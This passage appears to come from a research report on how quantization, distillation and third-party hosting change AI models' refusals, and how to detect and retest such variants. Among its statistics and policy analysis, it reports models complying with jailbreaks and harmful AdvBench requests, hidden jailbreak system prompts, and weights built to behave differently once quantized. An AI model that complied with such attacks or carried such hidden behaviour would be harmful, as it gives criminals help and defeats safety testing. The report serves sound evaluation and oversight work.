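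The local copy then scores every reply by how predictable it is. At each position, it ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the test looks up the rank of the token that appears in the reply. The score is the average of the natural logarithms of these ranks. A three-token reply with ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3 = 0.46, and a reply made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0.

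If the service's reply scores higher than 62 of the 100 local replies, its position is 0.62. The test breaks ties at random. A faithful service's position is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so over 100 prompts, about ten positions should fall in each tenth of the range. If 25 fell in the top tenth, the service would be choosing unlikely tokens too often.

The table compares the power of this test and the MMD test, with a limit of 100 calls to the service for each. Each figure is an average over hosts that send anywhere from none to all of their requests to the quantized copy.

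| Model | 4-bit, rank test (%) | 4-bit, MMD (%) | 8-bit, rank test (%) | 8-bit, MMD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2 | 62.5 | 13.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.6 | 50.0 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.2 | 21.4 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

A power of 4.9% at a 5% false alarm rate means the test detects nothing. Neither method can reliably detect 8-bit copies of Mistral or Gemma. Cai and colleagues had similar trouble detecting 8-bit copies with MMD. Its power stayed below 20% for the smaller models, and for larger ones it fell to about the false alarm rate when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantized copy. Gao and colleagues' 77.4% is a median over several kinds of change, some much easier to detect than 8-bit rounding.

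This weakness is less worrying because most studies of refusal also found that plain 8-bit rounding of the weights has little effect. The rank test is much better at detecting hidden jailbreak instructions, which matter more for safety. When Zhu and colleagues added such instructions to the system prompt, the test's average power was between 86% and 90%.

The researchers also tried the test on live services. Llama 3.2 3B differed clearly from the reference at two hosts, Nebius and Novita, but Gemma 2 9B at Nebius and Mistral 7B at Hugging Face did not. The MMD test flagged the Hugging Face endpoint every time because a space was missing at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position and made the comparison invalid. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test flagged it only 21% of the time.

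### Asking for a random number

Both of these tests require a local copy of the weights, which is a serious obstacle for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) proposed a less demanding check that needs only a second service the tester trusts, such as the developer's own.

The method asks a model to do a trivial task, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, and repeats the request many times. Models' answers are far from random, and the pattern differs from model to model. In Bruckner's data, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time. The full test has ten such tasks, including random animals, colours and coin flips, in four languages. The tester compares the answers from the two services and averages the differences into a distance between 0 (identical) and 1 (no answers in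 common).

Bruckner collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models for $34.44. With the cutoff set so that the two error rates were equal, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of true matches and wrongly accepted the same share of false ones. The rate was 10.6% when the test used only eight of the 40 combinations of task and language, or about 120 one-word answers.

Those figures measure how well the test distinguishes one model from another. Bruckner expects quantization to change the answers too, but the experiment included no copies known to be quantized, so it doesn't show how often the test would detect one. The experiment also excluded models that always reason before answering.

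Across 34 comparisons in the same data, the median distance between two hosts of the same model was 0.23, compared with 0.14 for two batches of answers from the same source and 0.46 for two different models. A typical pair of hosts therefore differed by more than chance but by much less than two different models.

In ten of the 34 comparisons, the distance was greater than the smallest 5% of distances between different models. Up to 95% of different-model pairs could still be further apart, so Bruckner's description of these hosts as differing more than two distinct models typically do is too strong. It does fit the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and Parasail, where the distance was 0.72.

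A single test soon goes out of date, but the queries are so cheap that customers could run this kind of check every day. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) measured the same models at different hosts in several waves and found that answer quality varied over time and between tasks. A host that did best on one task could do worse than its competitors on another.

### Why benchmark scores rarely reveal quantization

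A customer who suspects that a host has quantized a model might run a well-known benchmark and compare the score with the developer's. To test whether this would work, Cai and colleagues ran five models in their original format and in an 8-bit floating-point format. The table shows the average scores in percent, with the original first.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) |
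|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 61.6 | 20.4 / 15.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2 / 77.8 | 88.4 / 87.5 | 35.6 / 35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9 / 71.9 | 81.8 / 79.5 | 33.3 / 32.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.2 / 82.0 | 86.8 / 86.9 | 37.4 / 37.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1 / 58.7 | 36.0 / 32.3 | 9.0 / 7.6 |

Llama 3 70B's general knowledge score fell by about 0.3 percentage points. Mistral 7B lost 3.7 points on school maths, but the original model's score had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, so a customer who ran the test once couldn't tell whether rounding or chance had lowered the score. The clearest exception is Llama 3 8B, whose competition maths score fell by more than 5 points.

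Because the questions are public, a dishonest host could also recognise them and answer with the full model. Other simple checks did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text from the original models and text from the 8-bit copies, but the classifiers' accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Asking a model about itself may reveal its family name, but models almost never reported their own precision correctly.

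Some services also return log probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each token. These reveal small changes in the weights much better than text does. They are still not conclusive, because the same weights produce slightly different values on different processors and software versions. Many hosts also return only a few log probabilities or none.

Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most reliable solution. Some recent processors can run a program in a protected area and issue a signed statement of which program and weights are running there. Customers then have to trust the chip's maker instead of the host. In a test with Llama 3 8B, the protection reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by only 3% when it handled 64 at once. A busy host could probably accept that slowdown, but customers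 can't use the method unless the host offers it.

### What recent surveys of hosts have found

Since August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, has published an index of how closely hosts match the official weights. As a reference, the company runs the weights on its own machines, at the precision and settings the developer recommends. It gives every host the same three tests, which cover using tools, answering difficult science questions and recalling information from long documents. A host counts as equal to the reference if the difference in their scores is within the margin of error.

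The first results covered three open-weight models. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it. With GLM-5.2, some hosts cut replies off before the model had finished reasoning, and the strictest of them scored at most half the reference score on the science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on the tool test, compared with 37% for the reference.

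gpt-oss-120b is already a 4-bit model, so rounding may not be the cause. Artificial Analysis attributes the low tool scores to how hosts read and format the model's tool requests. The model also produced far less reasoning on some hosts at the same nominal setting. A host could therefore report its precision truthfully, use the exact weights OpenAI tested, and still provide a noticeably different service.

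In November 2026 Artificial Analysis added GLM-5.3 Flash and Muse Spark Open to the index. None of the index's three tests includes harmful requests, so a host could match the reference on all three and still refuse such requests less often. Shorter reasoning could plausibly affect refusals, especially in models trained to think about safety rules before answering, but the index doesn't measure this.

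Some developers check hosts themselves. In 2025 Moonshot AI released K2 Vendor Verifier, which sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to other hosts of its Kimi K2 model. It compares when each service calls a tool and whether the calls are valid. A developer is well placed to do this because it knows how the model should behave, and hosts have a commercial reason to fix the problems it finds. It could add harmful requests to the same tests with little extra work.

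Customers can't rely on price to choose a host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts of popular open-weight models charged within 5% of the official price, while their speed and the length of text they accepted varied widely. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* found that more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but that price did not reliably indicate answer quality.

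### Direct tests of safety

Much less evidence concerns safety itself. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* checks the public documents of seven developers and six hosts for a named version that the developer tested, a version name that customers can see in the service, and an explanation of which changes would lead to new tests. None of the 13 companies provided all three, which fits the gaps that Abraham and Bucknall found with their scorecard.

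The paper also reports four small experiments on live services. In one, different endpoints for DeepSeek V3 behaved differently. In another, a single service's behaviour depended on the language of the request. A third repeated the same test for 30 days to look for changes. The fourth examined replies that steer the user towards something safe without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. The paper concludes that behaviour can vary with all of these things, but that outsiders can't trace the variation to a particular cause. These experiments show that a safety result from one endpoint may not apply to another, but they are too limited to show how often this happens.

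The most extreme example involves a preview of a closed model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In June 2026 an independent researcher sent it 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, both through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies. The researcher used both routes at the same time, with the same model name, prompts and temperature. Eleven judge models labelled the replies. By the median judge's count, Gemini complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

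OpenRouter also lets customers choose between two Google services, which it labels Vertex and AI Studio. The researcher tested them separately and counted only replies in which the model explicitly marked the request as accepted. Gemini accepted 27 requests through Vertex and 2 through AI Studio, although both services returned the same dated version name. When the researcher compared OpenRouter with itself as a check, the gap disappeared, and Gemini accepted about 19% each time.

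The cause is unclear. About 10% of refusals through AI Studio cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the researcher's prompt, but none through Vertex did. When the researcher used Google's own API, 73% of refusals cited the rule. This suggests that Google's service added instructions customers can't see, but the model could also have invented the rule.

The researcher ruled out quantization, arguing that rounding noise would change answers equally in both directions. But Kaya's experiments show that the rounding errors in a particular build can consistently make a model more or less cautious. Quantization still seems an unlikely explanation, because the two services disagreed on 25 requests, all in the same direction, and plain 8-bit rounding has rarely caused a shift near that size.

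The gap also depended heavily on an unusual test prompt, which included an instruction to be as helpful as possible and a statement that the conversation might be used for training. When the prompt described the conversation as private, Gemini complied with 4.3% of requests through Vertex and 0.3% through AI Studio. Most of the differences in the original comparison involved requests about fraud, hacking, piracy and similar topics. On the 14 most dangerous requests, such as those about explosives, Gemini complied with two through OpenRouter and one through Google.

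Even a dated version name didn't guarantee stable behaviour. On the stricter count, the share of requests accepted through OpenRouter fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days, while the reported version stayed the same. Chance accounts for some of this, because the model answered each request only once on most days and gave different answers when asked again. The results show that two services can share a model name and version date and still give very different safety results, but a test of one model on 100 requests can't show how common this is.

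### Anthropic's accounts of its own faults

Developers' own services can also change by accident. In September 2025, after users complained that Claude had got worse, Anthropic published an account of three overlapping faults. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of that model's requests. Another, in the code that selects the next token, sometimes excluded the most likely token.

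Anthropic described these as quality problems and didn't report any effect on refusals. But the second kind of fault could in principle affect refusals. If the most likely opening is "I can't" and the software drops it, the model has to start some other way and may comply. A safety test of the same weights with working software wouldn't detect this.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a second account, of problems it traced to settings in its products. Neither account involved a decision to compress a model. The two accounts show that users can notice a real decline in a service and guess the wrong cause, as Dylan Patel may have done when he suspected that OpenAI had over-quantized o1.

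In the 2025 account, Anthropic also stated that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot verify this, though no published evidence contradicts it. The statement rules out switching to a cheaper version at busy times, but a company that always served an 8-bit version could truthfully say the same.

### A difference may have nothing to do with safety

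Failing one of these tests shows that a service's replies differ from the reference, but not why. The host might have quantized the weights, changed the temperature, added a system prompt, shortened the replies or introduced a bug. The missing space at Hugging Face was enough to fail the MMD test, though it presumably didn't affect which requests the model refused.

A change that matters for safety can also be too small for these tests to detect. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of harmful request 99% of the time and the host's version refuses it 95% of the time. Users who make such requests then get harmful help five times as often. If each reply is treated as either a refusal or an answer, MMD² with the same-or-different kernel is only 0.04² + 0.04² = 0.0032. It was 25 times as large in the earlier example, where the share of A answers fell from 90% to 70%. The tests are even less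 likely to detect the change if they use only harmless prompts, as most of them do.

To find out whether a host's version is less safe, an outsider therefore has to send harmful requests to both the service and the reference weights and have the same judge label all the replies. The general tests are still useful for deciding which hosts to examine first and for noticing when a service has changed since its last safety test.

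For closed models, outsiders have no reference weights to run. They can compare the developer's service with a cloud company's version of the same model, as Bruckner did with GPT-4. The distance between the OpenAI and Microsoft Azure versions was 0.39, well above the 0.23 that was typical for two hosts of the same model. This doesn't show which version, if either, was closer to the model OpenAI had evaluated.

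They can also compare a service with its past behaviour. Someone who saved thousands of replies on the day a system card came out could repeat the prompts every week and detect many later changes. But if the company had tested the model at 16 bits and served it at 8 bits from the first day, the saved replies would already come from the 8-bit version, so the weekly tests would not reveal the difference.

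## When is a test of the full model enough, and how much retesting does a variant need?

A popular model has too many variants for anyone to run every test on each one. Some tests of dangerous capabilities need experts or groups of volunteers in a laboratory, so developers often carry a result over from one model to another instead of repeating the test. This can be reasonable for such capabilities, because a full model's abilities usually limit what its variants can do. The full model does not limit its variants' refusals and other behaviour in this way, but these take much less work to test again.

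### The capability bound

Quantization discards information by rounding a model's weights, and distillation usually trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. Neither process normally gives a model a skill that the original lacked. If expert testers can't get useful help with a biological weapon from the full model, they probably won't get it from a 4-bit copy either.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, applies this argument to variants. Under the April 2025 version, if a model is below the "High" capability threshold, variants that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their capability has increased significantly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing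 another version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) uses similar reasoning. Google had found that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of its critical capability levels, and it relied on that result for Flash because Flash was less capable.

The argument has two parts:

ability of the variant ≤ ability of the full model < danger threshold

There is good evidence that quantization rarely adds ability. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used more than 20,000 benchmark questions to test three chat models with 8 to 70 billion weights and twelve quantized versions of them. Only one quantized version scored higher than its original, by 0.04 percentage points. Running the unquantized 8-billion-weight model on a different type of processor raised its score by more, 0.14 points. The questions tested general knowledge and reasoning, but there is no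 obvious reason why rounding its weights would make a model better at virology.

Showing that the full model is below the threshold is harder, because a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what people may later achieve with a model. A model that scores just below a threshold may actually be above it, and so may its copies. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, therefore treats comparisons between models as more reliable when both are far from a threshold.

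A cheaper model isn't always weaker. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that Flash scored 76.2% on a test of command-line programming, compared with 70.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, then the company's most generally capable model. Flash also scored higher on financial analysis (57.9% to 43.0%) but lower on abstract reasoning (72.1% to 77.1%). Google still relied on Pro's results for most types of dangerous capability, after concluding that Flash was not materially better in the areas that matter for severe risks. It ran additional cybersecurity tests because earlier models in the series had reached an alert threshold in that area.

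That seems a sensible way to divide the work, but it depends on Google's separate assessment of Flash. Arguing only that a cheaper model must be weaker would not have been enough. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) again carried over Pro's results, for a model that matched Pro's 54.2% on one coding benchmark.

### How a variant can be more dangerous than its original

A variant that refuses less can reveal ability the full model already had. Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 dangerous tasks but refuses half of them, so it scores 30. A quantized copy could solve only 58, but it refuses a tenth of them and scores about 52. The copy is slightly less capable but much more useful to a criminal. OpenAI avoids this problem by running its capability tests on a version that hardly ever refuses. The full model's score is a convincing upper bound on a variant's capability only if the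 developer tested the full model this way.

The bound doesn't help with a model that is above the threshold and relies on safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can treat a similarly capable model as safe if they give it similar safeguards. But a model's own refusals are one of its safeguards, and quantization may change them.

A cheaper model also lets an attacker try more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

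1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an attempt with the full model succeeds 2% of the time and an attacker can afford ten attempts, the chance that at least one works is 18%. Suppose a 4-bit copy succeeds 1.8% of the time but costs a quarter as much to run. The attacker can now afford forty attempts, and the chance rises to 52%. Testers can account for this by giving both versions the same budget of time or money instead of the same number of attempts.

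Distillation raises a different problem. The student learns from its teacher, but it also keeps skills from its starting model and may learn others from additional data, so the teacher's ability is not a strict limit on the student's. OpenAI's framework also covers "distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but someone has to test the student to discover such an increase.

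Experiments on unlearning have shown that quantization can also bring back knowledge a developer had tried to remove. In that case the right comparison is with the model before the removal. People can also deliberately prepare weights to behave differently once quantized, as Kaya notes, so a good result for a file from an untrusted source is weak evidence about how its quantized copies will behave.

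### Why refusal has no such bound

Rounding errors are much more likely to damage a difficult skill than to create one. Refusal is different because complying and refusing are both easy. A model that can write a phishing email can also write "I can't help with that", and a small error can switch it from either response to the other. Kaya found shifts in both directions. Bias and misaligned actions are similar, since a model needs no new skill to endorse a stereotype or call a tool it isn't supposed to use.

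Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reuses the dangerous-capability results of its base model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, but reports new content-safety tests. The new model's rate of policy violations was 5.4 percentage points higher across several languages and 0.4 points lower on the main text test. Google's reviewers judged nearly all of the losses to be false alarms or not serious, but the company would not have known to look at them if it had reused the safety scores too. Gemini 3.8 Flash was an update, not a quantized copy, but the same reasoning applies to variants.

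### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

A tester can check whether a variant refuses less by sending the same prompts to it and the full model and counting the replies that changed. Kaya did this for Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit build, using 400 jailbreak prompts.

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build didn't comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Original didn't comply | 13 | 207 | 220 |
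| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

On 54 prompts the original complied and the 4-bit build did not, and on 13 the reverse happened. The shift in compliance is therefore

(13 − 54)/400 = −10.3 percentage points

An approximate 95% interval extends this far on either side:

1.96 × √(54 + 13 − (54 − 13)²/400) / 400 = 3.9 percentage points

So the true shift on prompts like these is probably between about −14 and −6 points. If Kaya had used different prompts for the two versions, the margin of error would have been about 6.7 points, because one set might have contained harder jailbreaks than the other. Kaya would then have needed about three times as many prompts to reduce the margin to 3.9 points.

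The McNemar test (McNemar, 1947) uses only the 67 prompts on which the two versions differed. If quantization had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that 67 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 54 to 13 is about one in two million, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

The number of changed answers is not enough on its own to show whether a variant performs worse. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same unquantized Llama 3.1 8B twice at temperature 0, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the software or processor raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. One 8-bit build changed 8.7% of the answers with no loss of accuracy. An 8-bit cache changed 9.0%, but it turned significantly more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, lowering accuracy by 0.8 points.

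A tester also has to decide whether to combine results from different kinds of prompts. Another 8-bit build of the same model showed no significant loss across all six benchmarks together (p = 0.21), but it showed a significant drop on its worst benchmark, even after allowing for the choice of the worst of six (p = 0.014). In a safety test, a loss of refusals on biology requests could similarly go unnoticed when combined with results from hundreds of fraud requests. Testing both the total and the worst category makes this less likely, though each additional test raises the risk of a false alarm.

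### "No significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

Suppose a tester sends 50 harmful requests to two versions of a model. The quantized version answers four that the original refused and refuses one that the original answered. The McNemar test gives p = 0.38, so the difference isn't significant. But the quantized version complies an estimated 6 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval from about 3 points less often to 15 points more often. Even if all five changes had gone the same way, p would have been 0.06, so five changes were too few for the test to reach significance at the usual 5% level.

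In Kaya's study, too, a tester who stopped after 150 prompts might have concluded that the rounding errors were harmless. To check the method for adding these errors, Kaya built a 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B that contained the 4-bit build's exact errors and should have behaved almost identically to it. On the first 150 prompts, harmful replies from this copy rose by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the real build. On all 562 prompts, they rose by 4.8 points.

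A tester needs an equivalence test to show that two versions behave alike. The tester first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest shift that would not matter, and then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies within that margin. This is the same as running two tests, each with a 5% error rate, one to rule out a rise larger than the margin and the other to rule out a fall larger than the margin.

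Kaya used a margin of 5 points in either direction. With a forced start and a judge model labelling the replies, the 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B both passed, with intervals of −3.0 to +3.0 and −3.6 to +0.4. Neither passed with human labels, which covered far fewer replies and gave intervals of −9.1 to +10.7 for Llama and −10.8 to +0.3 for Qwen.

Passing on one kind of prompt is also weak evidence of how a variant will behave on another. The Llama build that passed this test became more cautious on jailbreaks.

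### How many prompts are enough?

If the true shift is zero, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test is approximately

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × c/d²

Here c is the label change rate and d is the margin, both as fractions. The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error rate of each test. The 1.282 gives a 90% chance of passing each one, and so about an 80% chance of passing both.

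With a label change rate of 10% and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 8.57 × 0.10/0.0025, or about 343 prompts. A margin of 1 point requires about 8,600 prompts, because dividing the margin by five multiplies the number of prompts by 25. The table shows other combinations. In Kaya's tests with a forced start, label change rates ranged from 3% to 10% at 8 bits and from 8% to 18.5% at 4 bits.

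| Label change rate | 5-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 103 | 643 | 2,570 |
| 10% | 343 | 2,142 | 8,567 |
| 18% | 617 | 3,855 | 15,421 |

These numbers are too low if the variant really has changed a little. With a true shift of 2 points, a 5-point margin and a label change rate of 10%, the test needs almost 700 prompts to give the variant an 80% chance of passing. Twenty rewordings of one request also provide less information than twenty separate requests.

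The right margin depends on how often the original fails. A margin of five percentage points may be acceptable for a model that already complies with 45% of jailbreaks. If the original complies with 1% of harmful requests, the same margin would allow a variant to comply with almost 6%, nearly six times as many.

Labelling the replies can be cheap. Kadadekar paid about $25 to have Claude Sonnet 4 label 11,470 of them. At that price, labelling both versions' replies to 343 prompts would cost about $1.50, and labelling them for the 8,567-prompt test would cost less than $40. Generating the replies costs extra, especially with a large model, and checking them by hand takes much longer.

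Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by removing questions whose answers are unlikely to change. They ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 questions at a low temperature and found that it got 5,604 of them either right every time or wrong every time. Removing these nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the questions on which a 4-bit build differed from the original. A developer comparing many variants would only have to identify these questions once.

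In safety tests, the shortcut leaves mostly close calls, so a shift on those prompts overstates the shift on ordinary requests. A tester who removed every clear case might also miss a badly damaged build that had started answering requests the original always refused. Keeping a random sample of the clear cases would be safer.

### Rare failures

Some failures matter even if they happen once in thousands of conversations. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

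In OpenAI's test of its dots agents, none of 16,600 simulated email attacks succeeded, which puts the failure rate for attacks of that kind below about one in 5,500. This estimate assumes that the attacks were independent, and it doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

Comparing two versions still requires many test requests. If the original and the variant both complete 300 requests without a failure, one could still fail ten times as often as the other, for example once in 200 requests instead of once in 2,000. To find rare but serious failures, testers have to run very large automated tests or search for prompts that cause them.

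### Can a cheap screen replace the test?

Kadadekar's index, which looks for changes in how a model words its refusals, is the most developed attempt at a cheaper check. It is called the Refusal Template Stability Index and combines four changes from the original:

index = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

The φ values measure changes in the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length of a refusal. Each runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest change in the study. The weights w are larger for features that correlated more closely with a loss of refusals. In the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the most common opening's share fell by 33.5 percentage points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The build's index was 0.43, above the cutoff of 0.10.

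The index flagged all ten dangerous builds in the audit, but Kadadekar had fitted it to those same results. Recalculating the weights with each build left out in turn didn't change the outcome, but this check kept the same features and cutoff. Even if the index had been fitted to other data, the 95% interval for the detection rate would extend down to 72% because there were only ten dangerous builds. Counting distinct openings alone would have flagged nine of the ten.

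The index can also fail badly when a model stops refusing, because there are no refusals to analyse. Kadadekar tried it on published replies from two different models, one of which had refused none of 100 jailbreaks. The formula returned 0, which would normally mean low risk, but Kadadekar reported the result as insufficient data. Simply counting refusals would have revealed the problem.

A small direct test is probably a better screen than the index. With 100 paired prompts, a one-sided McNemar test would detect a shift as large as the one in Kaya's Llama build about 80% of the time. It uses the same harmful requests as the index but needs no calibration. It can't show that a build is equivalent to its original, but it would catch many of the worst cases before anyone ran a larger test. File size, bit width and perplexity are even easier to obtain, but they don't reliably predict a loss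 of refusals.

### A graded scheme for retesting

The scheme below combines these arguments and is not an established standard. It assumes that the full model is well below every danger threshold and that its developer tested it with refusals removed.

| Variant | Dangerous capabilities | Refusal and other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new processor or software | Carry over | 100 paired prompts, to catch bugs |
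| 8-bit weights, no further training | Carry over | About 350 paired prompts |
| Weights at 4 bits or fewer, or any quantized cache | Carry over, but repeat tests of removed knowledge and tests with a time limit | At least 600 paired prompts, plus long answers and agent tasks |
| Quantized with further training | Repeat the main benchmarks, and the full tests if scores rise | All the developer's behaviour tests |
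| Distilled student | Compare with the teacher and the starting model, and repeat the full tests if it beats the teacher in a relevant area | All the developer's behaviour tests, as for a new model |

The prompt numbers are for a margin of about 5 points and should be higher for a model that rarely fails. If the interval for the shift doesn't fit inside the margin, the tester should add prompts or treat the build as different from its original. A build with any quantized cache should be tested like a 4-bit build, because some 8-bit cache formats have greatly reduced refusals. New software needs a check because it can introduce bugs. Kübler and colleagues saw a 4-bit build of Llama 3.3 70B drop from 57% to 18% on their benchmarks, which they attribute to a bug in the serving software vLLM. Even 100 prompts would have revealed a problem of that size.

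If the full model is near or above a threshold, the developer should repeat the relevant capability tests on every variant, with equal budgets, and test the safeguards with each variant in place. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are trying to test training snapshots instead and assume that later changes made little difference, but the techniques aren't yet reliable enough.

Each behaviour result applies to one build, so anyone who changes the quantization settings should run the paired test again. Developers can't do this for every copy that volunteers put online, but they could publish their own tested 4-bit builds with the prompts and the original model's labels. Volunteers could then test small models on their own computers, as Kaya did.

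## What do laws and company policies require for a variant?

None of the main AI laws or company policies requires a developer to repeat its safety tests just because it has quantized or distilled a model. They usually require new tests only if the model has changed in some important way, and the developer is normally the first to judge whether it has. The rules also focus on very serious harms, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so a variant that writes more phishing emails or more biased articles might not trigger them.

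Many variants escape the strictest rules because the original model is too small. The EU's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a status that the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California and New York set their limit at 10²⁶. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens each, which works out to roughly 7 × 10²³ operations for the smaller model and 6 × 10²⁴ for the larger one. Both fall below the compute limits, as do most of the models in the refusal experiments. The rules matter mainly for the very largest models, which researchers have seldom tested at different precisions.

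### How the EU Code of Practice treats versions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply, and regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the Act (CSET, Georgetown University, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral supported the Code, but Meta refused to sign it.

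Under the glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one "model" can have many versions, such as those fine-tuned for different purposes or given different tools or safeguards. A risk assessment covers all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, copies of them with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions.

The examples don't mention precision, but "used widely" could easily describe a quantized version. For example, a company might test a model at 16 bits and serve it to millions of people at 8 bits.

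Companies that sign the Code must also send the EU's AI Office a report describing the versions they offer and how the risks and safeguards differ between them. The Code doesn't specify whether a company should list its 8-bit and 4-bit builds separately or treat them as the same version. The public may never see the list, because companies need only publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises the chapter for this lack of transparency.

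A company must update its report when it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One of the Code's examples is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities, which might come from further training, new tools or more computation per answer. The Code doesn't list compression, but its examples aren't exhaustive, and compression that makes a model stop refusing many harmful requests could qualify. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

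If a company finds that twice as many jailbreaks about weapons work on its planned 4-bit version as on the full model, it would probably have to reassess the model before launch. A company that never compared the two versions would have no such finding to prompt a reassessment. The Code requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, but companies choose when to run them and don't have to do so when they change the precision.

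### Could a variant count as "similarly safe or safer"?

The Code sets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about it, which the Code assumes for a company's own models. Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions for the new model:

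- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

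A quantized copy should usually pass the benchmark condition, since rounding rarely improves a model, and many distilled students would pass it too. The last condition is harder to meet because it also covers propensities and safeguards, including refusals. A 4-bit copy that scores 59% on a virology test where the original scored 60% would pass on capability, but it may well fail on safeguards if it complies with 12% of dangerous requests where the original complied with 5%.

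The word "known" creates a loophole, since a developer who hasn't tested a copy's refusals doesn't know that they have changed. But developers must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover missing information and measurement errors. The published experiments give them a reason to check 4-bit copies and a stronger one to check distilled students. An 8-bit copy with unchanged safeguards could reasonably qualify after a short comparison. A student would need its own safety tests first, which removes much of the saving.

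If a variant qualifies, its developer doesn't need outside evaluators for the risk in question, doesn't have to give independent researchers free access to study it after release, and may be able to skip the regular six-month update and the public summary. The developer still has to run the benchmarks and justify to the AI Office the comparison with the reference model. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe enough, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

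Even when the full duties apply, outside researchers may not receive the version most people use. The Code requires companies to give them the most capable version and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. This makes sense for finding dangerous capabilities, but it could leave out a cheaper 4-bit version that refuses less often.

### When another company makes the copy

In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) cites quantization and distillation as examples of why it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The Commission treats everything a developer does after the large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer's own 4-bit copy therefore counts as the same model, and the duty to keep assessing the original's risks extends to the copy.

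The law is less clear about distilled students. A student made by further training the developer's existing model counts as part of that model, but one with its own large training run could count as a separate model. If that run took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the law would not presume that the student poses systemic risk.

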